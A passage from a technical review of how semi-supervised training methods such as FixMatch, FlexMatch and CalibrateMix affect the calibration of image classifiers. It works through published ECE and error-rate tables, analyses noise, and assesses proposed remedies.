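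Loh and colleagues varied the sharpening and other settings of PAWS, and the threshold of FixMatch, on CIFAR-100. Settings with better accuracy tended to have a lower ECE. But each setting affected both accuracy and ECE, so the experiment does not show how much sharpening alone changes calibration.

### Averaging and mixup

Averaging several predictions lowers confidence when they disagree about the most likely class. If one copy of an image gets the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gets (0.3, 0.7), the average is (0.6, 0.4). Its confidence is 0.6, while the mean of the two original confidences, 0.9 and 0.7, is 0.8. The confidence of an average can never exceed the average confidence, because no prediction gives any class a probability above its own largest entry.

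MixMatch sharpens the averaged prediction. With t = 0.5, the example above ends at 0.69, still below the original mean of 0.8. If both copies had given (0.8, 0.2), averaging would have changed nothing and sharpening would have raised the target to 0.94. Together, the two steps keep confidence lower on images whose predictions depend on how they were altered, and raise it on the others. If the network makes the same mistake on every copy, averaging does not lower its confidence in that mistake.

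Mean Teacher averages weights instead of predictions, so this guarantee does not apply to it directly. Loh and colleagues say they know of no formal proof that a running average of weights acts like an average of predictions.

Mixup changes both the images and the labels. It takes two training images and a random number δ between 0 and 1, and trains on the blends

$$x = \delta x_1 + (1-\delta)x_2, \qquad y = \delta y_1 + (1-\delta)y_2$$

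With δ = 0.7, a blend of a cat image and a dog image has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". If the network gives "cat" 0.9, the target minus the output is −0.2, so training lowers the network's confidence. If δ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the larger share of the blend averages 0.75. With ten equally common classes and hard labels, one pair in ten shares a class and has a target of 1, so the average target confidence is 0.775.

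These targets apply to blended images, but a test set contains ordinary ones. Mixup affects ordinary images indirectly, by encouraging the network's output to change gradually between training examples instead of jumping from one certain answer to another. In the experiments of Arazo and colleagues, it made incorrect predictions less certain. With 500 labels, it also cut the error rate from 52.4% to 32.1%, and to 13.7% when each batch had at least 16 labelled images. Part of the benefit for confidence may therefore have come from better pseudo-labels.

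MixMatch was surprisingly well calibrated in tests by Mishra and colleagues. They suggest that its use of both averaging and mixup may explain this, but they did not test either separately.

Mixup can also spread errors. Rahman and colleagues warn that random pairing often combines two pseudo-labelled images, since these greatly outnumber the labelled ones. If the network has mistaken a dog for a cat and a deer for a horse, the mixed image gets a soft target split between two wrong classes, "cat" and "horse". Training on it teaches the network to be less certain but also reinforces both mistakes.

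## Measured calibration of semi-supervised image classifiers

Pseudo-labelling raises confidence during training, and the resulting networks are overconfident on test images, often by more than 10 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues call such methods "significantly miscalibrated". The effect of the training method is harder to separate from that of the label shortage, because a less accurate network has more room to be overconfident.

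Most of the published figures come from three studies.

| | Loh and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Wide residual networks; ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Wide residual networks; ResNet-50 on large datasets | Small Vision Transformers, pretrained |
| Methods | Plain pseudo-labelling, FixMatch, UDA, PAWS | FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch | Mainly FixMatch, FlexMatch, FreeMatch |
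| Runs per result | One set of labels, no error bars | 3 | 3 |
| Bins | 10 equal-width | Not stated | Not stated |
| Supervised comparison | Accuracy only, on some datasets | Network trained on all the labels | Network trained on the same few labels, shown as a reliability diagram |

Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) later published the *CalibrateMix* study as *On the Calibration of Image Semi-Supervised Learning Models*.

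The studies also measure at different points in training. Loh and colleagues report the median accuracy of 20 saved versions of the network around the most accurate one, while Mishra and colleagues report the best version from each run. This choice affects ECE. When Mishra and colleagues trained FreeMatch on STL-10 with 40 labels, ECE was lowest at the start and rose during training.

### How ECE changes with the number of labels

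ECE falls steeply as the number of labels increases. The table shows results for FixMatch on CIFAR-100, where Loh and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues used the same type of wide residual network. All values except the number of labels are percentages.

| Labels | Study | Error rate | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Loh | 43.6 | 36.6 | 93.0 |
| 400 | Rahman | 44.5 | 35.9 | 91.4 |
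| 2,500 | Rahman | 29.9 | 21.2 | 91.3 |
| 4,000 | Loh | 25.8 | 18.3 | 92.5 |
| 10,000 | Loh | 21.9 | 14.7 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | Rahman | 22.9 | 15.7 | 92.8 |

The two studies agree closely, which is reassuring because they trained their networks separately.

The last column estimates the network's mean confidence as accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the mean confidence if every bin is overconfident, and is an upper limit if some bins are underconfident.

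On this estimate, mean confidence was between 91% and 93% whether the network had 400 labels or 10,000, while the error rate halved. The extra labels brought accuracy closer to confidence by making the network more accurate. UDA shows the same pattern in the results of Loh and colleagues. Its ECE fell from 49.1% with 400 labels to 15.3% with 10,000, but its estimated mean confidence was about 93% both times.

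More labels can also lower mean confidence. Loh and colleagues tested a method similar to FixMatch on sorting photonic crystals into five groups. These crystals are materials with a repeating structure that controls light. With 1% of the labels, the error rate was 45.0% and the ECE was 38.5%. With 10%, these fell to 21.2% and 9.8%, and the estimated mean confidence fell from 93.5% to 88.6%.

The highest ECE for FixMatch in these studies is 55%. Loh and colleagues measured it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They labelled 10% of the images in each class, and the error rate was 71.4%.

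### ECE as a share of the error rate

Since ECE cannot exceed the error rate when every bin is overconfident, dividing one by the other gives a rough way to separate calibration from accuracy. Under the same assumption,

$$\frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{error rate}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{mean confidence}}{\text{error rate}}$$

The ratio is 0 when the network's mean confidence equals its accuracy, and 1 when the network assigns 100% confidence to every answer.

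The next table applies this to the results of Rahman and colleagues. Each cell gives the ECE and the error rate in percent, followed by the ratio.

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Fully supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 2.9 / 4.9 = 0.58 | 3.0 / 4.9 = 0.60 | 2.2 / 4.6 = 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 21.2 / 29.9 = 0.71 | 19.6 / 26.8 = 0.73 | 6.8 / 19.4 = 0.35 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.1 / 2.0 = 0.54 | 1.2 / 2.1 = 0.56 | 0.4 / 2.2 = 0.18 |
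| STL-10, 1,000 | 4.2 / 6.2 = 0.68 | 4.3 / 6.1 = 0.71 | 24.1 / 34.4 = 0.70 |
| ImageNet, 10% | 9.4 / 43.5 = 0.22 | 9.9 / 40.1 = 0.25 | 6.6 / 21.1 = 0.31 |
| WebVision, 10% | 12.5 / 44.5 = 0.28 | 10.8 / 42.0 = 0.26 | 7.6 / 27.5 = 0.27 |

WebVision is a large dataset of images collected from the web.

The clearest evidence against semi-supervised training comes from CIFAR-100. FixMatch had an estimated mean confidence of 91%, compared with 87% for the fully supervised network, even though FixMatch's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower. Lower accuracy alone would not explain FixMatch's higher confidence.

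On ImageNet the order was reversed. FixMatch had a higher ECE than the supervised network, but its error rate was twice as high and its estimated mean confidence was only 66%. Its mean confidence fell further below 100%, relative to its error rate, than the supervised network's did. On WebVision this shortfall was about the same proportion of the error rate for both networks.

Rahman and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets. The pseudo-labels may have raised confidence less on ImageNet because many unlabelled images never passed the confidence threshold. A result from Loh and colleagues is consistent with this: PAWS, which has no threshold, had an ECE of 18.6% and an error rate of 25.6% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels. Its ratio of ECE to error was 0.73, similar to the ratios on CIFAR-100. However, this is only weak evidence, because PAWS differs from FixMatch in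 many other ways.

STL-10 is different because most of its images have no labels, so the "fully supervised" network trained only on the small labelled set. FixMatch, which also used the unlabelled images, cut the error rate from 34.4% to 6.2% and the ECE from 24.1% to 4.2%. The ratio of ECE to error rate hardly changed, so the whole reduction in ECE can be put down to better accuracy.

### The choice of supervised baseline

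The fully supervised networks on the other datasets had 10 to 200 times as many labels as the semi-supervised networks in the table, so the two groups differ in both the number of labels and the training method. A network trained on the same 2,500 CIFAR-100 labels without any unlabelled images might also have been badly overconfident.

For a fairer comparison, Mishra and colleagues trained a supervised baseline on only the few labelled CIFAR-100 images and compared three pseudo-labelling methods with it. The semi-supervised networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. This is the most direct evidence that the training method harms calibration. However, it covers one dataset, and the paper shows the result in reliability diagrams without listing the baseline's ECE in its main tables.

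Supervised results also vary a lot between studies, so the apparent effect of semi-supervised training depends heavily on the baseline. The ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-100 had a ratio of 0.59, much closer to FixMatch's 0.71 than to the 0.35 of the supervised network here. On CIFAR-10 their ResNet-110 had a ratio of 0.74, higher than FixMatch's 0.58. Compared with those networks, semi-supervised training would look only slightly harmful on CIFAR-100 and harmless on CIFAR-10. The comparison within one study is more reliable, however, because networks and training recipes differ between studies.

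### FlexMatch results above the error rate

The ratio table leaves out FlexMatch because Rahman and colleagues report an ECE higher than its error rate in five of its ten settings on the four smaller datasets.

| Dataset and labels | ECE | Error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 29.5% | 27.7% | 1.8 |
| SVHN, 40 | 10.2% | 7.9% | 2.3 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 7.8% | 6.8% | 1.0 |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.6% | 29.8% | 5.8 |
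| STL-10, 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 3.2 |

This is possible only if some bins are underconfident. An overconfident bin's gap cannot exceed its error rate, so overconfident bins together contribute at most the overall error rate to ECE. Underconfident bins must contribute at least the difference shown in the last column.

FlexMatch may have been underconfident on SVHN, where an accuracy of 92% with a mean confidence of 82% would give an ECE of 10 points. This explanation is hard to believe for STL-10 with 40 labels, because the mean confidence would have to be about 35%. The ECE and error rate may instead come from different points in training. In the study by Loh and colleagues, plain pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labels also has an ECE slightly above its error rate (19.7% against 19.0%). The accuracy there is a median over several saved networks, so the two figures may not describe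 the same network.

FlexMatch's ECE was also unstable. With 2,500 CIFAR-100 labels, its standard deviation over three runs was 7.2 points, compared with 0.35 for the error rate. I would not rank the methods by these ECE values.

The finding that FixMatch and FlexMatch were right less than 65% of the time when their confidence was above 0.9 probably describes the networks trained with only 400 labels. With 2,500 labels, both networks were at least 70% accurate overall, so the finding could hold only if their most confident predictions were less accurate than the rest.

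### Pretrained transformers

Mishra and colleagues chose Vision Transformers partly because earlier work had found them better calibrated than convolutional networks, which makes them a harder test of whether semi-supervised training causes overconfidence. Pretraining also made the experiments practical by cutting the time to train FreeMatch on CIFAR-100 from 12 days to 10 hours.

The next table gives ECE and error rate in percent.

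| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 | 27.8 / 31.3 | 22.0 / 28.3 | 18.3 / 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 13.5 / 19.4 | 12.0 / 17.6 | 11.6 / 16.2 |
| EuroSAT, 20 | 8.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 7.9 | 3.5 / 4.7 |
| EuroSAT, 40 | 4.7 / 6.6 | 4.5 / 7.1 | 3.2 / 4.5 |
| STL-10, 40 | 10.3 / 16.1 | 9.7 / 13.3 | 10.5 / 14.9 |
| STL-10, 100 | 5.8 / 8.1 | 5.9 / 8.4 | 5.2 / 8.8 |

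With 400 CIFAR-100 labels, FixMatch had an ECE of 13.5%, compared with about 36% for the wide residual networks trained from scratch. Most of that improvement came from higher accuracy, since the ratio of ECE to error rate fell only from above 0.8 to 0.69. Across all 18 results in the table, the ratio ranges from 0.59 to 0.89, with a median of 0.71. The more accurate networks were about as overconfident, relative to their error rates, as the less accurate ones. SimMatch, which uses soft labels, had a somewhat lower ratio of 0.62 with 1,000 CIFAR-100 labels.

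Some results differ between the paper's tables. For FixMatch with 400 CIFAR-100 labels, the ECE is 13.5% and the error rate 19.4% in the main results, but 15.8% and 19.7% in a later comparison. The column headings for error and ECE also appear to be swapped for FixMatch and FlexMatch in that comparison. For FreeMatch on STL-10 with 100 labels, the error rate is 8.8% in one table and 7.6% in another. These discrepancies don't change the overall conclusions, but they are as large as some of the differences between methods.

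For FreeMatch, the paper also reports adaptive ECE (ECE with equal-mass bins). In five of the six settings it is within about 0.1 points of ordinary ECE. For example, both are 18.27% on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. On STL-10 with 40 labels, ordinary ECE is 10.5% and adaptive ECE is 9.4%. The choice of bins hardly matters when nearly every bin is overconfident, so the agreement in the other five settings supports using accuracy plus ECE as an estimate of mean confidence.

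Class-wise ECE gives a misleading comparison between CIFAR-100 and STL-10 because its upper limit is 2% with 100 classes and 20% with ten. FreeMatch's class-wise ECE was 0.41% on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels and 2.45% on STL-10 with 40, although its ordinary ECE was much higher on CIFAR-100. As a share of the upper limit, class-wise ECE was also higher on CIFAR-100.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

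Chance variation in these results comes both from the finite test set and from the choice of labelled images and the random seed.

For a network that is overconfident in nearly every bin, ECE has about the same sampling error on the test set as accuracy does. This is roughly 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 with an error rate of 30%. The 14.4-point gap between FixMatch and the supervised network is far larger, as are the gaps between label counts in the first results table.

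The ImageNet reversal is also too large to be explained by test-set noise. Even with only 25,000 test images and 15 bins, noise would add at most about 1 point to the ECE of a calibrated network with either error rate, and less to that of an overconfident one. If FixMatch's ECE were a point higher and the supervised network's a point lower, the ratios would be 0.24 and 0.26, and their order would not change. But Rahman and colleagues give no standard deviations for ImageNet, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

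The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear. With 250 or 4,000 labels, the ECEs of the three semi-supervised methods are 0 to 0.8 points above that of the supervised network. These differences may be due to noise, since a perfectly calibrated network with a 5% error rate could have an average ECE of up to 0.7 points from noise alone, assuming 15 bins. With 40 labels, FixMatch's ECE of 5.4% is 3.2 points above the supervised value, which noise is unlikely to explain.

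The two studies that used CIFAR-10 also got different results for FixMatch with 250 labels. Rahman and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% and an error rate of 4.9%, while Loh and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.1% and an error rate of 5.8%. The difference in ECE is too large to be test-set noise, so it probably comes from the labelled images, the training details or when each team measured it during training. It is also larger than most of the differences between methods on this dataset.

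On SVHN, FixMatch's ECE is 0.6 to 0.7 points above the supervised network's. The test set is large and the networks are rarely wrong, so the sampling error is about 0.1 points. The difference may be real, but it is too small to matter much in practice. Noise could account for much of the supervised network's ECE of 0.4%, so its ratio of 0.18 is unreliable.

Variation between runs matters more when there are only a few labels per class. On EuroSAT with 20 labels, Mishra and colleagues report an ECE of 8.4% for FixMatch (standard deviation 5.3 points) and 3.5% for FreeMatch (standard deviation 1.4 points). Three runs are too few to separate these methods reliably. On STL-10 with 100 labels, the three ECEs are within 0.6 points of each other and the standard deviations are 0.9 to 2.3 points, so there is no evidence of a difference.

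### Do accuracy and calibration go together?

Loh and colleagues conclude that better calibration goes with better accuracy in semi-supervised training, and their results show this pattern when calibration is measured by ECE. However, ECE would fall as accuracy rose even if training had no effect on confidence. If every network had a mean confidence of 93% and was overconfident in every bin, ECE would equal 93% minus accuracy, and the two would have a perfect negative correlation.

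On CIFAR-100, FixMatch's measured ECE fell by 21.9 points as the number of labels rose from 400 to 10,000. If the ratio of ECE to error rate had stayed at its starting value of 0.84, the fall in the error rate would still have lowered ECE by 18.2 points. The remaining 3.7 points reflect less overconfidence relative to the error rate.

A better test is whether more accurate networks also have lower ratios, or whether ECE ever moves against accuracy. There are several cases where it does:

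- The supervised baseline of Mishra and colleagues was less accurate than the pseudo-labelling methods trained on the same labels, but better calibrated.
- MixMatch had an error rate of 37.7% with 200 CIFAR-100 labels, compared with 31.3% for FixMatch. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless found it surprisingly well calibrated.
- On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, PAWS in the study by Loh and colleagues had a much lower error rate than FixMatch in the study by Rahman and colleagues, 25.6% against 43.5%, but about twice the ECE.

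ECE can also change while accuracy stays about the same. Mishra and colleagues trained the three methods on versions of CIFAR-100 with classes of unequal size. The ECEs were 9.5 to 10.5% when the labelled and unlabelled images had the same imbalance, and 7.7 to 8.6% when the imbalance among the unlabelled images was reversed. The error rates were about 15% in both cases. The standard deviations are up to 1.8 points, so any one of these differences in ECE could be due to chance, although ECE fell for all three methods.

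The training curves from Loh and colleagues are stronger evidence of a real connection. With 400 CIFAR-100 labels, FixMatch and UDA learned well at first, but then test accuracy fell as their average confidence on unlabelled images kept rising and more of the accepted pseudo-labels were wrong. Because confidence also rose, lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the rise in ECE. This fits the earlier account of confirmation bias, though it doesn't show whether the wrong pseudo-labels or the overconfidence came first.

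Accuracy predicts ECE well when the same method is trained with different numbers of labels, but poorly across different methods. A fall in ECE alone is not evidence that a method has made the classifier's confidence estimates more reliable.

### When pseudo-labels improve calibration

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, found that pseudo-labels lowered ECE on two of four image datasets and raised it on the other two. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), keeping the labels of half the training images. The network trained on only the labelled images for the first half of training, then generated pseudo-labels for the other images and trained on both sets for the second half.

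Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Chan and colleagues, who found in some experiments that unlabelled data improved the calibration of Bayesian models. That study examined covariate shift, where the test inputs differ from the training inputs, whereas the results above are from standard test sets.

To explain why pseudo-labels can help or hurt, Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple two-class model. Each image is a list of d numbers, x. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, follow normal distributions centred at θ and −θ, with variance 1 in every direction. The classifier averages the labelled examples to get its weights, w, and computes the probability of the positive class:

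$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,w\cdot x}}$$

When the classifier gives this output, the true probability of the positive class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\rho\,w\cdot x}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{w\cdot\theta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The correct logit is thus ρ times the classifier's logit. The classifier is calibrated if ρ = 1 and overconfident if ρ is between 0 and 1. In this model, temperature scaling with T = 1/ρ would calibrate the classifier exactly.

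With n labelled examples, ρ is approximately

$$\rho \approx \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + d/n}$$

The term d/n comes from random errors in the estimated weights. These errors make w longer, which makes the logits larger, without bringing the direction of w closer to that of θ. A classifier with few labels and many dimensions is therefore overconfident before it is trained on any pseudo-labels.

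Suppose d = 400, n = 100 and θ has length 2. Then ρ is 0.5, so the logits are twice as large as they should be. The classifier is right 92% of the time with a mean confidence of 96%. If it then labels a very large set of unlabelled images, and those are averaged in the same way, the random errors mostly cancel, accuracy rises to 98% and ρ becomes about 1.04. The true calibration error falls from about 4 percentage points to about 0.2. The first of the paper's two theorems on pseudo-labelling is that calibration improves in settings like this, where labels are scarce relative to the number of dimensions and the classes are far enough apart.

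The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which labels are plentiful. In one dimension, with the classes centred at +1 and −1, enough labels make w almost exactly 1, and the classifier is calibrated. It then labels new images by the sign of x. A positive image at −0.5 gets a negative pseudo-label, so it adds +0.5 to the average instead of −0.5, which makes the classes look further apart than they are. With a very large unlabelled set, w rises to 1.17. Accuracy stays at 84%, but the true calibration error rises from zero to about 2 points. More unlabelled images would not help, because every such mistake increases w.

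The model leaves out important parts of methods such as FixMatch. It uses every pseudo-label, without a threshold, and fits the weights by averaging. Repeating the procedure in the one-dimensional example would give the same pseudo-labels and the same weight of 1.17, whereas gradient descent on hard labels can keep raising confidence. This difference may explain why the result for scarce labels does not hold for the networks of Mishra and colleagues, which had only a few labels per class and still became worse calibrated than their supervised baseline.

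## Ways to reduce overconfidence in semi-supervised training

Researchers have tried several changes to semi-supervised training that should make networks less overconfident. Each change also tests an explanation, because if a team removes a suspected cause and overconfidence falls, that cause becomes more plausible. But ECE also falls when accuracy rises, so it helps to split each fall into two parts. For a network that is overconfident in every bin,

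$$\text{fall in ECE} = \text{rise in accuracy} + \text{fall in mean confidence}$$

For example, if a method lowers ECE from 20% to 14% and raises accuracy by 5 points, mean confidence has fallen by only 1 point. The splits below are estimates because they use this formula.

### Limiting the differences between logits

Mishra and colleagues blame the min-entropy part of the loss, which raises the winning logit on images whose weak and strong copies get the same predicted class. They add a penalty that discourages the winning logit from rising too far above the others on those images:

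$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{agreeing}}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_{i,j} - z_{i,k} - m\big)$$

Here m is the margin, the largest logit difference that is not penalized, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a margin of 10 and a winning logit of 14, a class with logit 6 adds nothing to the penalty and a class with logit 1 adds 3.

On CIFAR-100 the margin was 10, which still allows very high confidence. If all 99 other logits are exactly 10 below the largest, the confidence is 1/(1 + 99e⁻¹⁰), or 99.6%. The penalty can push confidence below 99.6%, though, because it is summed over the classes. If 90 unlikely classes have logits more than 10 below the largest and the second-largest logit is within 10, the penalty lowers the largest logit but not the second-largest, so the gap between them shrinks.

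For FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, the penalty lowered ECE from 27.8% to 21.6% and the error rate from 31.3% to 27.6%. By the formula above, 3.7 of the 6.2 points came from higher accuracy and 2.5 from lower confidence. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of method, dataset and label count, and the error rate fell in 16. The median ratio of ECE to error rate fell from 0.71 to 0.66, so the networks remained clearly overconfident.

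If min-entropy causes the overconfidence, the penalty should work best when applied only to the agreeing images. Mishra and colleagues report that also applying it to the disagreeing images hurts every method. The table shows their CIFAR-100 ECE and error rate in percent, with the swapped column headings for FixMatch and FlexMatch corrected.

| Method and labels | No penalty | Agreeing images only | All images |
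|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, 200 | 27.8 / 31.3 | 21.6 / 27.6 | 19.3 / 25.7 |
| FixMatch, 400 | 15.8 / 19.7 | 13.5 / 18.6 | 13.0 / 19.2 |
| FlexMatch, 200 | 22.0 / 28.3 | 19.7 / 26.5 | 21.0 / 27.6 |
| FlexMatch, 400 | 12.0 / 17.6 | 11.6 / 18.2 | 13.4 / 19.6 |
| FreeMatch, 200 | 18.3 / 23.9 | 14.9 / 21.4 | 20.9 / 27.4 |
| FreeMatch, 400 | 11.6 / 16.2 | 10.4 / 16.1 | 12.4 / 18.8 |

The claim holds for FlexMatch and FreeMatch but not for FixMatch. With 200 labels, FixMatch had a lower ECE and error rate when the penalty covered all images. The differences for FixMatch are within the variation between its three runs, so they don't show which version is better. For FreeMatch with 200 labels, the gap is 6 points, about four times the standard deviation.

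Even the FreeMatch result doesn't establish that min-entropy causes the overconfidence, because pseudo-labels also fail to correct the network's mistakes, and a limit on the logits would reduce overconfidence from either cause. SimMatch, which uses soft labels, gained little from the penalty. With 1,000 labels, its ECE fell from 9.6% to 9.2%, which is less than the variation between runs.

The largest improvement, for FreeMatch on STL-10 with 40 labels, is doubtful. ECE fell from 10.5% to 3.7%, but only from 9.4% to 8.4% when computed with equal-mass bins. Mishra and colleagues had tuned the margin to 4 for this case, which limits confidence to about 86% with ten classes. If many predictions are just below that limit, they fall into one or two equal-width bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Equal-mass bins would separate these predictions. The discrepancy could also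 come from an error in the table.

Label smoothing and focal loss, two standard remedies from supervised training, did worse than the penalty. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, label smoothing raised FreeMatch's ECE from 18.3% to 23.6%, and focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult images, raised it to 24.4%. Both also raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points.

### Bayesian last layers and weight averaging

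Loh and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a single set of weights estimates uncertainty poorly. They replace the last layer with a Bayesian one, in which each weight has a learned mean and standard deviation. For each unlabelled image, the method draws several sets of weights and averages the class probabilities they produce. This adds only 2 to 5% to training time.

The draws also provide a new way to select pseudo-labels. Suppose three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 for one image, and 1.00, 0.99 and 0.92 for another. Both average 0.97, so a confidence threshold would accept both or reject both. The new method ranks the first image higher because its standard deviation is 0.008, compared with 0.036 for the second. The share of each batch that the method accepts rises gradually at the start of training and then stays fixed, at 75% on CIFAR-100.

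For UDA on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, ECE fell from 49.1% to 31.0%, but accuracy rose from 44.0% to 59.7%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for 15.7 points of the 18.1-point drop in ECE. For FixMatch with 10,000 labels, accuracy stayed at 78.1% and ECE fell only from 14.7% to 13.9%.

The UDA version combined several changes, which Loh and colleagues added one at a time on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels.

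| Version of UDA | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sharpening temperature 0.4 | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| With Bayesian averaging | 73.0% | 18.4% |
| With softer targets, temperature 0.9 | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| With selection by variance | 75.3% | 16.7% |

Bayesian averaging alone changed almost nothing, and most of the fall in ECE came when the targets were also softened. At a temperature of 0.4, sharpening turns a two-class prediction of 0.60 into a target of 0.73, while at 0.9 the target is 0.61. The fall in ECE supports the view that the form of the target raises confidence. However, the comparison doesn't include softer targets without the Bayesian layer, and each result comes from one set of labels.

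The Bayesian layer lowered confidence most clearly in PAWS. With 400 labels, ECE fell from 45.5% to 37.2% while accuracy rose by only 2.9 points, so about 5.4 points of the drop came from lower confidence.

Loh and colleagues also produced pseudo-labels with averaged weights. They used either a running average, as Mean Teacher does, or stochastic weight averaging, which counts every version of the network after a chosen point in training equally. For PAWS with 4,000 labels, both cut ECE from 23.2% to 19.3% and raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On CIFAR-10, ECE dropped and accuracy jumped soon after they switched on stochastic weight averaging, which makes coincidence unlikely. Averaging did not help in every setting. On ImageNet, stochastic weight averaging left the ECE of PAWS at 18.6%, and for FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, a running average raised ECE slightly, from 18.3% to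 18.8%.

Mishra and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on their pretrained transformers. Combined with FixMatch, it reached an ECE of 25.0% with 200 labels and 16.8% with 400, and it helped only with 200 labels. This is weak evidence against the method, because they found it hard to tune and were comparing it with their own.

### Selecting pseudo-labels by stability

Loh and colleagues describe an earlier method, introduced by Rizve and colleagues in 2021, that uses uncertainty to select a better-calibrated subset of pseudo-labels. Such methods address overconfidence by changing how pseudo-labels are selected.

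Fang, Feng and Lin, in *VCC-INFUSE*, combine confidence with three measures of how stable a prediction is:

- how uncertain the average prediction is when the method randomly switches off connections in the last layer
- how much the prediction has changed since the previous epoch
- how far the network disagrees with a copy that has averaged weights, after the two swap last layers

A small additional network turns these into a corrected confidence for selecting pseudo-labels. The published formula for the network's training target lowers the score as confidence rises, which is presumably a misprint.

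With FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, ECE fell from 16.9% to 14.7% and the error rate from 26.5% to 25.3%. Nearly all of the ECE improvement depended on the comparison between epochs, without which ECE was 16.6%. With FixMatch, ECE fell from 20.8% to 19.5%. Better selection seems to help a little, but the training targets still increase confidence on every selected image.

### Mixing easy and hard images

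CalibrateMix changes the targets themselves. Rahman and colleagues designed it to get the softening effect of mixup without blending two wrong pseudo-labels.

1. For each image, compute the logit of its label or pseudo-label minus the largest other logit, and average this margin over training.
2. Split the labelled and unlabelled images in each batch at their median margins. Images at or above the median count as easy and the rest as hard.
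3. Pair each easy labelled image with a hard pseudo-labelled one, and each hard labelled image with an easy pseudo-labelled one. Choose the partner at random from the 5% that look least similar to the network.
4. Blend each pair and train on the blends as well as on the ordinary images.

Every blend therefore contains one true label. Rahman and colleagues report a mixing coefficient of 0.4, so the labelled image's class gets 0.4 of the target and the pseudo-label's class gets 0.6, unless the two classes are the same.

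The table compares this with random mixup and label smoothing for FixMatch on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives ECE and error rate in percent.

| Training | 400 labels | 2,500 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 35.9 / 44.5 | 21.2 / 29.9 | 15.7 / 22.9 |
| Random mixup | 38.1 / 50.5 | 14.8 / 27.2 | 8.7 / 20.8 |
| CalibrateMix | 35.4 / 44.1 | 12.7 / 28.3 | 8.7 / 22.3 |
| Label smoothing | 34.1 / 44.6 | 17.4 / 29.8 | 7.6 / 23.6 |
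| CalibrateMix and label smoothing | 31.7 / 44.1 | 12.9 / 28.6 | 7.1 / 22.5 |

With 2,500 labels, CalibrateMix lowered ECE by 8.5 points. Only 1.5 points came from higher accuracy, and the rest came from lower confidence, which fell from about 91% to 84%. But random mixup lowered ECE by three quarters as much and had a lower error rate than CalibrateMix. With 10,000 labels, the two methods had the same ECE, and random mixup was again more accurate.

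The careful pairing mattered most with 400 labels, where random mixup raised the error rate by 6 points. FixMatch is wrong on almost half the test images in this setting, so random blends probably contain many wrong pseudo-labels. CalibrateMix avoided the increase in error but barely improved on plain FixMatch.

Random mixup also had a lower ECE than CalibrateMix for FlexMatch with 2,500 labels, 26.7% against 28.2%. I give this result little weight because Rahman and colleagues report an ECE of 29.5% for unmodified FlexMatch in this setting, while Fang and colleagues measured 16.9%.

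Label smoothing did much better here than in the tests by Mishra and colleagues. For SoftMatch with 2,500 CIFAR-100 labels, it cut ECE from 19.6% to 7.9%, compared with 13.9% for CalibrateMix. On easier datasets it raised SoftMatch's ECE, from 3.0% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and from 1.2% to 7.8% on SVHN with 1,000 labels. The likely reason is underconfidence, since a fixed amount of smoothing suits only networks with a certain accuracy. Smoothing by 0.1 over ten classes sets the target for the labelled class to 0.91, but these networks were right 95 to 97% of the time.

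ECE can fall even when a classifier becomes much less accurate. When Rahman and colleagues mixed all kinds of pairs from the start of training, without the usual warm-up period, SoftMatch's ECE with 400 CIFAR-100 labels fell from 26.4% to 16.5%, but its error rate rose from 37% to 87%.

### Calibrating against labelled validation images

Pseudo-labels give the network no signal that its predictions are wrong, so another approach is to get that signal from true labels. *CaliMatch* does this for a harder problem, in which some unlabelled images belong to classes missing from the labelled set. A network with labelled examples of only cats and dogs, for instance, might confidently label a truck "dog" and then train on that label. The method therefore trains a classifier and a detector for unknown classes, and calibrates both.

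After each epoch, the method measures the classifier's accuracy on labelled validation images in bins of confidence. It then uses these accuracies as softened targets for the labelled training images. If the classifier has a confidence of 0.97 on a training image but is right on only 80% of the validation images in the same bin, the true class gets a target of 0.80 and the other classes share the remaining 0.20 equally. The amount of smoothing therefore adapts to the network, unlike the fixed 0.1 above. The method also learns a temperature at the same time, and it applies its confidence threshold of 0.95 to the corrected probabilities.

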